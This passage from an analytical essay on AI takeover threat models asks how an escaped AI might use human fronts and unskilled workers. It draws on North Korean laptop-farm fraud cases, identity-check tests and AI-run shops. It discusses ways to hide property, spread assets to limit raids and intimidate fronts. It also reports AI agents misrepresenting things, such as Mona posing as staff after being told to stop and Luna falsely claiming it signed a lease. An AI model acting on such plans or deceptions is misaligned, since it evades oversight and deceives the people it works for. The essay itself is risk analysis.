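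States have since taken different approaches. Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that lets the members of a company hand much of its management to programs running on a blockchain. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. These bans don't clearly defeat Bayern's argument, which relies on the company having legal rights, not the AI. A 2025 Ohio bill addressed the problem more directly by proposing to bar AIs from serving as company officers, directors or managers. No court seems to have ruled on whether software can control a company without members, so neither side's reading is settled.

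### The people who lent their names to North Korea

North Korea has thousands of skilled programmers who could work remotely for American companies, but sanctions prevent those companies from knowingly hiring them. An AI would be in a similar position, able to do the work but lacking an acceptable identity. The programmers get hired by stealing identities and paying people in the United States to make their false identities believable.

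The largest case below involved Christina Chapman of Arizona. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she helped North Koreans get jobs at 309 US companies using 68 stolen identities. The companies sent work laptops to her home, where she kept them running so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. Investigators call this a laptop farm. She also received wages in her own bank accounts and sent the money abroad. The scheme brought in more than $17 million.

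Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey ran a more elaborate operation. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes how they used shell companies with no employees or operations to make overseas IT workers look legitimate and to collect the workers' pay. Kejia Wang supervised at least five other people in the United States, who together hosted hundreds of computers. One of the workers used a defense contractor's laptop to take technical data covered by US export controls.

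The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes two smaller cases. Matthew Knoot hosted laptops in Nashville for a worker using the stolen identity of "Andrew M.", and Erick Prince used his company to supply workers he knew were abroad and using false names.

| Helpers sentenced | US companies | Revenue | Paid to helpers | Prison sentence |
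|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 309 | Over $17 million | $176,850 | 8.5 years |
| Kejia and Zhenxing Wang | Over 100, using at least 80 identities | Over $5 million | Nearly $700,000, shared among six people | 9 years, and 7 years 8 months |
| Prince | Over 64 | Over $943,000 | $89,000 | 18 months |
| Knoot | At least 4 | Over $250,000 | $15,100 | 18 months |

The figure for Chapman's pay comes from Fortune (2025), which reports that the court ordered her to hand over the same amount she had charged. She therefore received about 1% of what the scheme earned, and the Wangs and their colleagues about 14%. These are small shares for help the workers couldn't do without. An FBI official said after Chapman's sentencing that even North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens".

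The Justice Department reported in November 2025 that three men in Georgia had let overseas workers apply for jobs under their names, and that two of the men had taken drug tests for the workers. One of the three, a serving soldier, received at least $51,397, and the others received $3,450 and $4,500. The workers' salaries came to about $1.28 million. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, instead sold stolen identities, which workers used to get jobs at 40 companies. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*.

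The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes a growing list of services that the workers pay people to perform, which now includes appearing on camera, sitting through interviews and giving fingerprints. The workers look for Americans who are short of money and tell them invented stories, for example that the client is an Eastern European displaced by the war in Ukraine. Some of these helpers are unwitting, while others know they are deceiving an employer but not necessarily for whom. A person fronting for an AI could likewise know about the deception without knowing that an AI is behind it.

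Some North Korean programmers have even begun to use human helpers for the programming itself. They get a job and then pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do it. The person the company thinks it hired, the person who appeared on camera and the person writing the code may all be different people.

### How the schemes came to light

The official accounts give more detail about searches than about what first raised suspicion. Agents searched Knoot's home in August 2023 and Chapman's that October. At Chapman's they found more than 90 laptops, with notes identifying the company and stolen identity linked to each. Searches of eight places in the Wang case recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. The Justice Department (2026) credits close cooperation between private companies and law enforcement in the most recent operation,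 which led to charges against 14 people.

The FBI says no single sign reliably identifies one of these workers. It advises companies to combine weak signals, such as remote-control software on a work laptop and frequent changes of bank account or address, and to check identity both at hiring and throughout employment. It also warns that aggressive controls would hurt honest applicants, which limits how strict employers can be.

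Many schemes lasted for years. The Wangs' ran from about 2021 to October 2024 and Prince's from mid-2020 to August 2024. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse two other Americans of hosting laptops from 2019 to 2026 for a group that earned over $3 million from about 70 companies. If so, a borrowed identity can last long enough for an AI, which might need its front for only a year or two.

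These cases may also make discovery look more common than it is. The schemes described here, including the alleged one, earned about $28 million over several years. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, cites a US Treasury estimate that North Korea's remote workers brought in nearly $800 million in 2024 alone. Much of that money presumably came from outside the United States or from schemes that investigators have already disrupted, so the comparison doesn't give a detection rate. But many workers were evidently still getting paid. In August 2026, *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026) reported that one had been working for a federal agency.

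The FBI says the workers in these schemes now keep fewer laptops in each place so that one raid does less damage. In June 2025, the FBI searched 21 suspected laptop farms and seized about 137 laptops, according to the Justice Department, an average of between six and seven per site. The searches in Texas in September 2026 covered more than 40 homes, and the whole operation yielded about 187 devices, fewer than five per home. Spreading out the laptops requires recruiting more people, each of whom might reveal the scheme.

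### What AIs can do at an identity check

An AI might not need helpers as North Korea does, because it might be better at forging an identity. The UK AI Security Institute tested this in RepliBench (2025), a set of 86 tasks covering the abilities an AI would need to copy itself and survive without permission. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on many of them. It and the other models could rent computing power from cloud companies but struggled with the identity checks that financial firms require. The institute concluded that models might soon be able to replicate if they improved in their weak areas or had human help, which is a version of the substitution claim.

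The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests include simplified identity checks, but the 60% covers many kinds of task, so it doesn't show how often models passed those checks. The institute doubted that models could yet complete the whole sequence undetected in the real world. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2025, so the earlier failures are weak evidence of what models could do now.

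The false identities that Mythos 5 created in July 2026 show that a model can invent people when a website requires little proof of identity. Banks require more proof, and some checks, such as giving fingerprints in person, require a body, which no improvement in a language model would provide. Where a check can be done entirely online, however, a human front may be needed only until AIs can pass it themselves, a skill they are already acquiring.

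### What one signature is worth

An AI with a human front needs much less capability when something has to be signed. Someone with a clean record and a real address can open a bank account in an afternoon, whereas an AI without such a person would have to deceive a bank whose staff and software check for fraud. The front doesn't need to be clever. Chapman was useful because she had a home in Arizona and would do what the workers asked.

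An AI that uses a person as its legal front depends on that person, who legally owns everything. Chapman had to forfeit $284,555.92 that was due to go to the North Koreans, which suggests that she was holding more of their money than she had earned from the whole scheme and could have made more by keeping it. The temptation would be far greater with the "AI headquarters" that allies would own on an AI's behalf. A front paid $10,000 a month would need more than 400 years to earn $50 million, the estimated cost of the modest server site, and could instead sell the chips, knowing that the AI couldn't sue.

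North Korea limits its losses from seizures by moving its money quickly. In the Wang case, investigators seized 29 financial accounts that held only tens of thousands of dollars, although millions had passed through the scheme. An AI can do the same with cash, but not with a building full of servers, which must stay in one place, under somebody's name, while the AI uses it.

Threats are another way to control a front. According to Greig, the FBI has said publicly that North Korean workers have hired people to go to laptop hosts' homes and intimidate them. An AI could presumably hire such people too. But threats also give the front a new reason to call the police, and the people hired to make the threats could report what they saw.

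Arrest is a greater danger to an AI than theft, because an arrested front can lead investigators to everything held in their name. Knoot lied to investigators and destroyed evidence after his home was searched, which shows that a front may stay loyal for a while even when caught, but the search still ended his laptop farm. Chapman and both Wangs eventually pleaded guilty. Eight other people charged in the Wang case remained at large in April 2026, so losing the American fronts didn't lead to the capture of everyone behind them. A server site, however, can't leave the country to avoid seizure as a person can to avoid arrest.

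Using several fronts reduces the damage from each arrest but makes an arrest more likely. Suppose each front independently has a 10% chance of arrest in a given year. If one front holds all the AI's property, the AI has a 10% chance of losing it all that year. If the AI divides the same property equally among ten fronts, it loses the same amount on average, but the chance that police arrest at least one front rises to 65%. Dividing the property is worthwhile only if no front can expose the others. The fronts would need separate accounts, stories and suppliers, and the AI would have to keep all of them consistent whenever a bank or tax office asked a question.

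An AI that already works inside a large company can avoid most of these problems. The company has bank accounts, leases and suppliers who know it, and its staff may approve a purchase without asking which system proposed it. This is why Agent-5 in *AI 2027* never needs a front. An AI that has escaped its developer and must acquire its own property needs one most, but it would depend on a person who could take the property or be arrested while holding it.

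## How well people work under AI direction

A legal front needs little more than a clean record and a willingness to sign, but people who wire servers or run experiments have to do the work properly. An AI might get skilled work out of unskilled people by telling them what to do at every moment. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, described such a future to Patel as "really scary". As Al-Sibai reports in *Anthropic Researchers Warn That Humans Could End Up Being “Meat Robots”*, he imagined AIs that can do everything except physical tasks. They would use people as "human meat robots", watching them through cameras and directing them through earphones and glasses.

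Kokotajlo describes a version of the same idea, in which an AI coaches untrained builders by phone. He told 80,000 Hours that the AI would correct each mistake as it happened, saying, "No, not there, the other way". Both men assume that ordinary people can do skilled work if an AI supplies the knowledge. If they are right, an AI could use almost any willing adult and wouldn't have to recruit the particular engineers whom Lee considers so hard to replace.

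Bricken and Kokotajlo both imagined AIs far better than today's. The substitution claim is about weaker AIs, so experiments with existing models are a reasonable test of it, though the results go out of date quickly.

### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do this kind of laboratory work, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading language models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet without AI. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that modeled the work of making a virus. They worked alone, without written procedures,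 and could retry a task as often as they liked.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the trial can't rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate or sharply reduced it.

The AI group looked somewhat better on other measures. In one of the central tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

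This surprised most of the biologists and skilled forecasters who had made predictions, according to the research nonprofit METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the trial. By early 2025 an OpenAI model already outscored 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation for the gap, and it fits with both groups rating YouTube more helpful than any AI model. As the weeks passed, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

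However, some of the failures were the AI's fault. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat logs and notebooks for a task that starts with planning on a computer. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 of those 60 used a plan that could have worked. Twelve of the 29 (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 had used a workable plan and succeeded at that same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. So good advice might have doubled the number of successes, but more than half would still have failed. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who found a workable plan despite bad advice were presumably better than average at the rest of the work too.

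Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial probably understates what a novice could do with AI now. METR recommends a new trial about every six months, partly because companies released four leading models during this one. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

Other tests mostly find larger benefits for work on paper or on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI makes a non-expert almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult procedure. The UK institute also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but this does not show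 that they succeeded because of AI. The finding is compatible with Active Site's result, in which a few people in each group succeeded.

Active Site's trial also tested less intensive help than Bricken's earphones and cameras, because participants decided for themselves when to ask for it. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, and 40% of them never uploaded a picture. A novice often doesn't know that anything has gone wrong, so an AI that watched continuously could catch mistakes these participants never asked about.

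### Coaching that can see the result

A medical trial published in 2021 by the cardiologist Akhil Narang and colleagues came closer to continuous coaching. After brief training, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned the hearts of 240 patients while software tracked the ultrasound picture and gave them instructions for moving the probe. Specialists judged about 99% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber.

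With a machine's guidance, novices did something like skilled work on this one task. But the nurses were used to handling patients, and engineers had built the software for this purpose. The picture also shows immediately whether the probe is in the right place, whereas a laboratory novice may wait days to find out that something went wrong. Building work probably falls in between, because a crooked beam is visible at once but badly mixed concrete isn't. Public trials of AI coaching in construction and repair seem to be rare, so it is hard to say how well Kokotajlo's builders would do.

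The evidence on computer work is better. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned AI access among 673 final-year IT apprentices at German vocational schools. Access raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training. The effect is large, but an AI can do much of an IT task itself and leave the person to copy the answer, which it can't do for work that requires a pipette or a wrench. Apprentices who knew more about AI tended to gain more, so an AI that hired people couldn't count on the same improvement from all of them.

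AI coaching may also leave people less able to work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on problems such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who lost access to AI after about ten minutes of help did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The effect might not carry over to tasks as different from arithmetic as wiring a building. If it did, a covert crew would struggle whenever the connection failed or the AI had to stop communicating to avoid attention.

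### Shops with an AI manager

Managing staff for months includes hiring people, ordering supplies and noticing when a worker stops turning up, as well as coaching. The safety startup Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of real shops to test whether the agents can do this.

The first, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), had no staff of its own. The model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The store lost money, and employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value. A second phase used newer models and better tools, such as software for keeping customer records, and Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Because the models and tools changed together, it is hard to know how much each helped. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*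 notes that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained.

Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles and games, has human staff managed by an AI agent called Luna. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a company card and told it to make a profit. Luna picked the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the workers, whom it supervises partly through security cameras. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while having trouble with a website's country menu. Luna also claimed to have signed the lease, but Andon Labs had signed it. The lab's staff still approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise.

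Luna was also surprisingly lenient. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, so it spent months issuing warnings and arranging extra training. It recommended dismissal only after the lab told it to look up its own rules, and humans reviewed and carried out the decision. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that "a human boss would probably fire them much sooner". Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so this is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

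In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by another agent, Mona, which used Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) reports that Mona advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers without human help. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), it also arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Karnofsky's "AI headquarters" would need some of these jobs done too, but Mona did them for a lawful business with a real company behind it.

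The daily running went much worse. Mona ordered too much bread on some days and forgot it on others, and it bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Willison (2026) quotes the lab's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, though some of that spending was for setup.

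Andon Labs then switched Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a barista describes the new version as much more attentive, checking the stock down to the box and asking why a table didn't order cinnamon buns. But on the day of the visit, Mona hadn't ordered any cinnamon buns, and most of the menu was unavailable. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

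These shops' trouble keeping track of orders and staff is better evidence of how well an AI directs people than their lack of profit. Many human owners also fail to sell coffee or candles. A hidden server site needs no customers, but it does need someone to remember which parts are on order and to notice when a technician stops coming.

In June 2025 the AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, asked a group of AI agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The agents organized an event in a San Francisco park, which a human volunteer hosted and about two dozen people attended.

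### Fifty steps in a row

Small errors add up over a long job. If a coached worker gets each step of a 50-step job right 98% of the time, and nobody corrects the mistakes, the chance that the whole job works is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

The AI could instead check each step and have the worker repeat any it finds faulty. If the checks catch a fraction *d* of the failures, each step ends up right with probability 0.98/(1 − 0.02*d*), and the job succeeds with that probability raised to the power of 50. In the table, each step is assumed to take a day and each check a tenth of a day.

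| How the work is checked | Chance the job works | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 36% | 50 days |
| After each step, catching half of failures | 60% | 56 days |
| After each step, catching 90% of failures | 90% | 56 days |
| After every ten steps, catching every failure and redoing all ten | 100% | 62 days |
| Only at the end, catching every failure and starting again | 100% | 138 days |

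Spending six extra days to check each step can raise the chance of success from 36% to 90%. Finding errors only at the end is much worse. An AI could check a server site's wiring step by step, but some experiments reveal errors only at the end.

This arithmetic is too optimistic because it assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. That is reasonable for a slip such as a loose cable, but if the AI's instruction was wrong, a careful worker will repeat the mistake. The novices in Active Site's trial had unlimited attempts, and 94% of them still didn't complete the three central tasks.

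Some steps also can't be repeated. A worker might ruin the only available part, or say something strange to a customs officer. If five of the 50 steps are like this, the job can't succeed more than 90% of the time, however well the AI checks the rest.

### What better AI would fix

Interface friction includes delay, misunderstanding, checking, refusal and turnover. Better AI should greatly reduce misunderstanding and make checking easier, but it can do much less about delay, refusal and turnover.

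Many of Mona's misunderstandings happened because it didn't know what was in the room or what it had already done. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the repeated orders on the agent's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Better memory and a camera in the storeroom would probably prevent most of these errors. Until then, the AI relies on staff who know what the business is for, and workers on a covert project might not know the project's purpose.

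Better models should also be able to judge more from a photograph or video, so they could check more steps as they happen. But a camera can't show a fault that hasn't appeared yet, and a worker who wants to hide bad work can point it somewhere else.

Delay is mostly outside the AI's control. It can answer a question in seconds, but the worker still has to walk to the storeroom, and officials reply on their own schedule. Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an employee's name because it expected a faster reply to a human. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it did so again under a colleague's name after being told to stop. This would be a serious risk for an AI with something to hide, since one phone call to the employee would reveal the deception.

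The shops provide little evidence about whether people would refuse an AI's instructions. The work is lawful, and Andon Labs formally employs Luna's staff with guaranteed pay and legal protection, so they have few reasons to object. More persuasive AIs might win over some reluctant people. Workers can also cause trouble without refusing anything. Mona's baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". This was harmless in a café, but a covert project would be unlikely to survive that kind of exposure.

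People also leave. In Active Site's trial, 25 of the 153 participants (16%) dropped out or missed too many sessions within eight weeks. If workers left a secret project at that rate, a crew of ten would have only a 17% chance of keeping everyone for eight weeks. A good AI coach would make each departure less disruptive because it would remember the whole job and could start teaching a replacement the same day, though each replacement would be another possible witness.

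## How many people an AI needs and what that does to timelines

The number of people an AI needs affects how soon a takeover could happen and how secure the AI's control would be. For an AI with a crew of ten, losing one worker is a minor problem. An AI that depended on ten million people would lose workers every day, and a large strike could cut off its power.

### Needing nobody

Cotra proposed forecasting self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that could keep copying itself without any humans, because people were arguing about whether artificial general intelligence already existed. At first, such AIs might fit more copies onto the same chips by making their code more efficient. Once they had to expand their hardware, they might also need to protect it from geomagnetic storms and invent new technology as materials ran short.

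The milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AIs can do. If AIs knew how to run every power plant but humans still did the work, the AIs might not have enough robots to keep the grid running after a sudden plague. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay AI adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026), published in Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes stages of automation. For any sector of the economy, she asks how output would change if people could no longer work in it. Farm output would fall to zero, because combine harvesters need people to operate them.

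| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without humans, machines still produce something, however little |
| Parity | Removing the AIs would hurt output more than removing the humans |
| Supremacy | Removing the humans would increase output |

AI has already reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner can only slow the program down. Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants. In April 2026 she thought AI research was very close to adequacy, though she expected AI agents to get stuck within weeks if all the human researchers vanished. She guessed that parity might come a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy a year after that, because companies would by then effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands.

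Self-sufficiency is close to adequacy in AI production but slightly more demanding. If machines alone could make 1,000 chips a month while 2,000 wore out, they would have reached adequacy, but the AI population would still shrink. Supremacy in production comes much later, and human help could matter only before then. Cotra expects that by that point every country would rely on a fully automated military and AIs could trivially take over if they wanted to.

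### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. In his debate with Cotra, Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots have better hardware than software, in which case new software could make existing machines much more useful. Lee thinks the hardware is inadequate too. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a robot might go back to the factory after a week with a worn-out elbow motor. He expects that even after someone builds a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, it will take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more that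 are cheap and easy to repair.

Lee also thinks companies will often have little reason to automate the last part of a job. A machine bolted to a factory floor may do 95% to 99% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid could, while a person carries parts and fixes breakdowns. If so, commercial incentives could leave people doing a small but essential share of the work for decades. Tacit knowledge is another reason for his caution.

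Cotra thinks AIs much smarter than people could avoid the need for humanoid robots by directing laboratory work and developing tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it might require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He points out that airplanes outperform birds in some respects, yet nobody knows how to build one that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

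### A thousand people or tens of millions

Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which an AI directs unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. This is a less demanding milestone than self-sufficiency. Lee thought it could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people, not the thousand Cotra suggested.

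Part of this was a misunderstanding. Cotra imagined millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with a few thousand people filling the gaps, as in a highly automated factory where someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee still thought thousands was too few, because so many jobs have to be done on site, but he wasn't sure whether the number should be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

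Lee also argued against the idea that an AI might need only a small number of people. If it needed only a thousand, it could instead use a thousand humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them. An AI that needed so few people would therefore already be almost self-sufficient. This argument assumes that robots can do the jobs, even if unreliably, so it fails if the thousand people are needed for tasks no robot can manage even once, such as freeing a jammed machine in a crawl space.

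Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AIs. Lee's figure is similar, but it is for a future society that an AI runs through unskilled workers. Neither figure comes from a count. Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain, find out how many humans could die today without affecting the AIs, and track how the answer changes. This study would be hard, partly because the same electrician may serve both a data center and a hospital.

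The number of people an AI needs also depends on what it wants to keep running. If it only had to run its existing chips for a year, it would need people for power, cooling and repairs, but hardly any miners or chip engineers. To keep growing indefinitely, it would need all of these workers. An AI that had just seized control might therefore need far fewer people than it would a decade later, unless robots had replaced human workers by then.

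The arithmetic supports Cotra's view that the number of people an AI needs matters for threat models, since coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough for an AI that needed only a few thousand people. The table assumes an illustrative wage of $50,000 a year.

| People an AI needs | Share of humanity | Yearly wages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 800 | $500 billion |
| 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 | $5 billion |
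| 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | $50 million |

Only a large economy could supply ten million workers with suitable skills in the right places, so an AI that needed that many would have to keep something like normal life going. If it needed only a thousand, they could be the staff of one company or the members of a cult. Everyone else would lose most of their leverage, since a general strike that didn't include those thousand would do the AI little harm. An AI could reach that point long before it could survive without any people.

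If an AI needs 20 million people today, that number has to halve about 14 times to reach 1,000. That would take 14 years at one halving a year and seven years at two. Nobody knows whether the number is falling, because the AI industry is also hiring people to build data centers and power plants.

### When helpers bring a takeover forward

An AI can use a route to takeover only once it has every capability the route requires. Human helpers make that date earlier only if they can supply the capability the AI would otherwise gain last.

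To put this more exactly, suppose that good enough robots arrive in year *R*, the ability to recruit and direct people arrives in year *H*, and the last of the other requirements arrives in year *O*. Without helpers, the route opens in the later of *O* and *R*. With helpers, the AI can use people or robots, whichever it can manage first. Helpers therefore bring the date forward by

*R* − max(*O*, *H*)

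years, or by nothing if this is negative. The dates below are invented to show how the model works and aren't forecasts.

| Case | Hacking | Strategic planning | Recruiting and directing people | Robots | Opens without helpers | Opens with helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots last | 2028 | 2030 | 2029 | 2038 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Planning last | 2028 | 2038 | 2029 | 2034 | 2038 | 2038 |
| Recruitment last | 2028 | 2030 | 2040 | 2038 | 2038 | 2038 |

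Helpers bring the takeover forward by eight years when robots are the last capability the AI gains. They make no difference when planning comes last. They also make no difference when recruitment comes last, because the AI then gets robots before it learns to manage people. If it learned to manage people in 2036 instead of 2040, helpers would bring the takeover forward by two years.

If the three cases were equally likely, helpers would bring takeover forward by an average of 2.7 years. But this average is a bit misleading, because the actual figure would be either eight years or zero.

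The model treats each capability as arriving all at once, which is especially unrealistic for recruitment. Errands look possible now, while novices with AI help mostly failed at difficult laboratory work in 2025. *H* therefore depends on the job, and a route that needs both couriers and chemists is possible only once the harder of the two is. The dates when capabilities arrive also aren't independent. Managing people takes planning, so an AI that was slow to learn to plan would probably also be slow to learn to manage people.

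Helpers could even delay a takeover, although the formula never gives a negative answer. An opening date is only when a takeover becomes possible, and an AI that misjudges its chances may act too early. If an AI tried with helpers in 2030 and got caught, people might respond with safeguards that still worked in 2038.

### Seizing, holding and surviving

People who give dates for an AI takeover often mean different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six such events, including the development of an AI with particular abilities, the point when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover and the death of every human. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the point of no return matters most, and that it could come long before any AI had the power to rule the world. AI persuasion tools might,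 for example, divide people so badly that they could no longer respond sensibly to the danger.

Human help has different effects on when an AI could seize control, hold it, and survive without people. To seize control, the AI could use human helpers instead of robots. The workforce needed to hold control already exists, so an AI that captured governments intact might hold control from the first day without new technology. To survive without people, the AI would need machines that can do every essential job. Humans could help build them, but the AI would have to be able to maintain them after the humans are gone.

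An AI might therefore seize control in 2030, for example, and not become self-sufficient until 2040. For those ten years it would depend on the people it ruled. The takeover still might not be reversible, because it would be hard for workers to organize a strike.

Extinction is different, because an AI that wanted to survive would wait until it was self-sufficient before killing everyone. An AI might not wait if it didn't care about surviving or wrongly believed it was ready. Cotra also allows that AIs might find a creative way to build the robots they needed after a sudden die-off, which could tempt an AI to act before it was self-sufficient.

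Some skeptical arguments apply mainly to extinction. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, argues that hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilization would take far too long for AI to kill everyone within the decade. This is a serious objection to *AI 2027*, which places the killing in 2030, after the robots are built. But the delay wouldn't prevent an AI from ruling a human workforce in the meantime. Kaveh also argues that nobody could prepare a synchronized attack across the world without being noticed, an objection that would apply to some seizures of control.

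*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) disputes that an AI could easily seize control. Steckler takes recent AI hacking incidents seriously but doubts that they are precursors to rogue AIs overthrowing governments by military force. If Steckler is right, *O* would be late in the model, and hired labor would do little to bring the takeover forward.

Christiano is much more worried about the near future. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on November 16, he said the risk of AIs taking over or disempowering humanity within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also gave roughly a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. He was giving the chance of an unlikely event within one year, while Cotra's ten years is the time by which she thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not, so the nine-year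 gap doesn't show how long an AI would depend on people. But if her guess about today's workforce is roughly right, an AI that took over in 2027 would start out depending on tens of millions of people and would have to keep them working or replace them extremely quickly.

### Which case current forecasts suggest

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now expects AI to have the necessary intellectual abilities very soon. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They roughly mean that an AI company would rather have only its AIs than only the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, and so be able to automate all white-collar work, before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial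 deliberate slowdown.

Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They infer that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Simple extrapolations now put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and a version of their model adjusted to fit METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027. The model so recently underestimated the pace of progress that it is a shaky basis for exact dates.

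Others expect this to take longer. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

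White-collar work includes strategy, law and managing people remotely, so if the AI Futures Project is right, most of the model's *O* and *H* could arrive around 2027 or 2028. Neither of the project's milestones requires good robots, so robots could come last, which is the case where human helpers make the most difference. However, strangers might still report an AI that was better than any human manager, so *H* might arrive later than we would expect from the AI's test scores.

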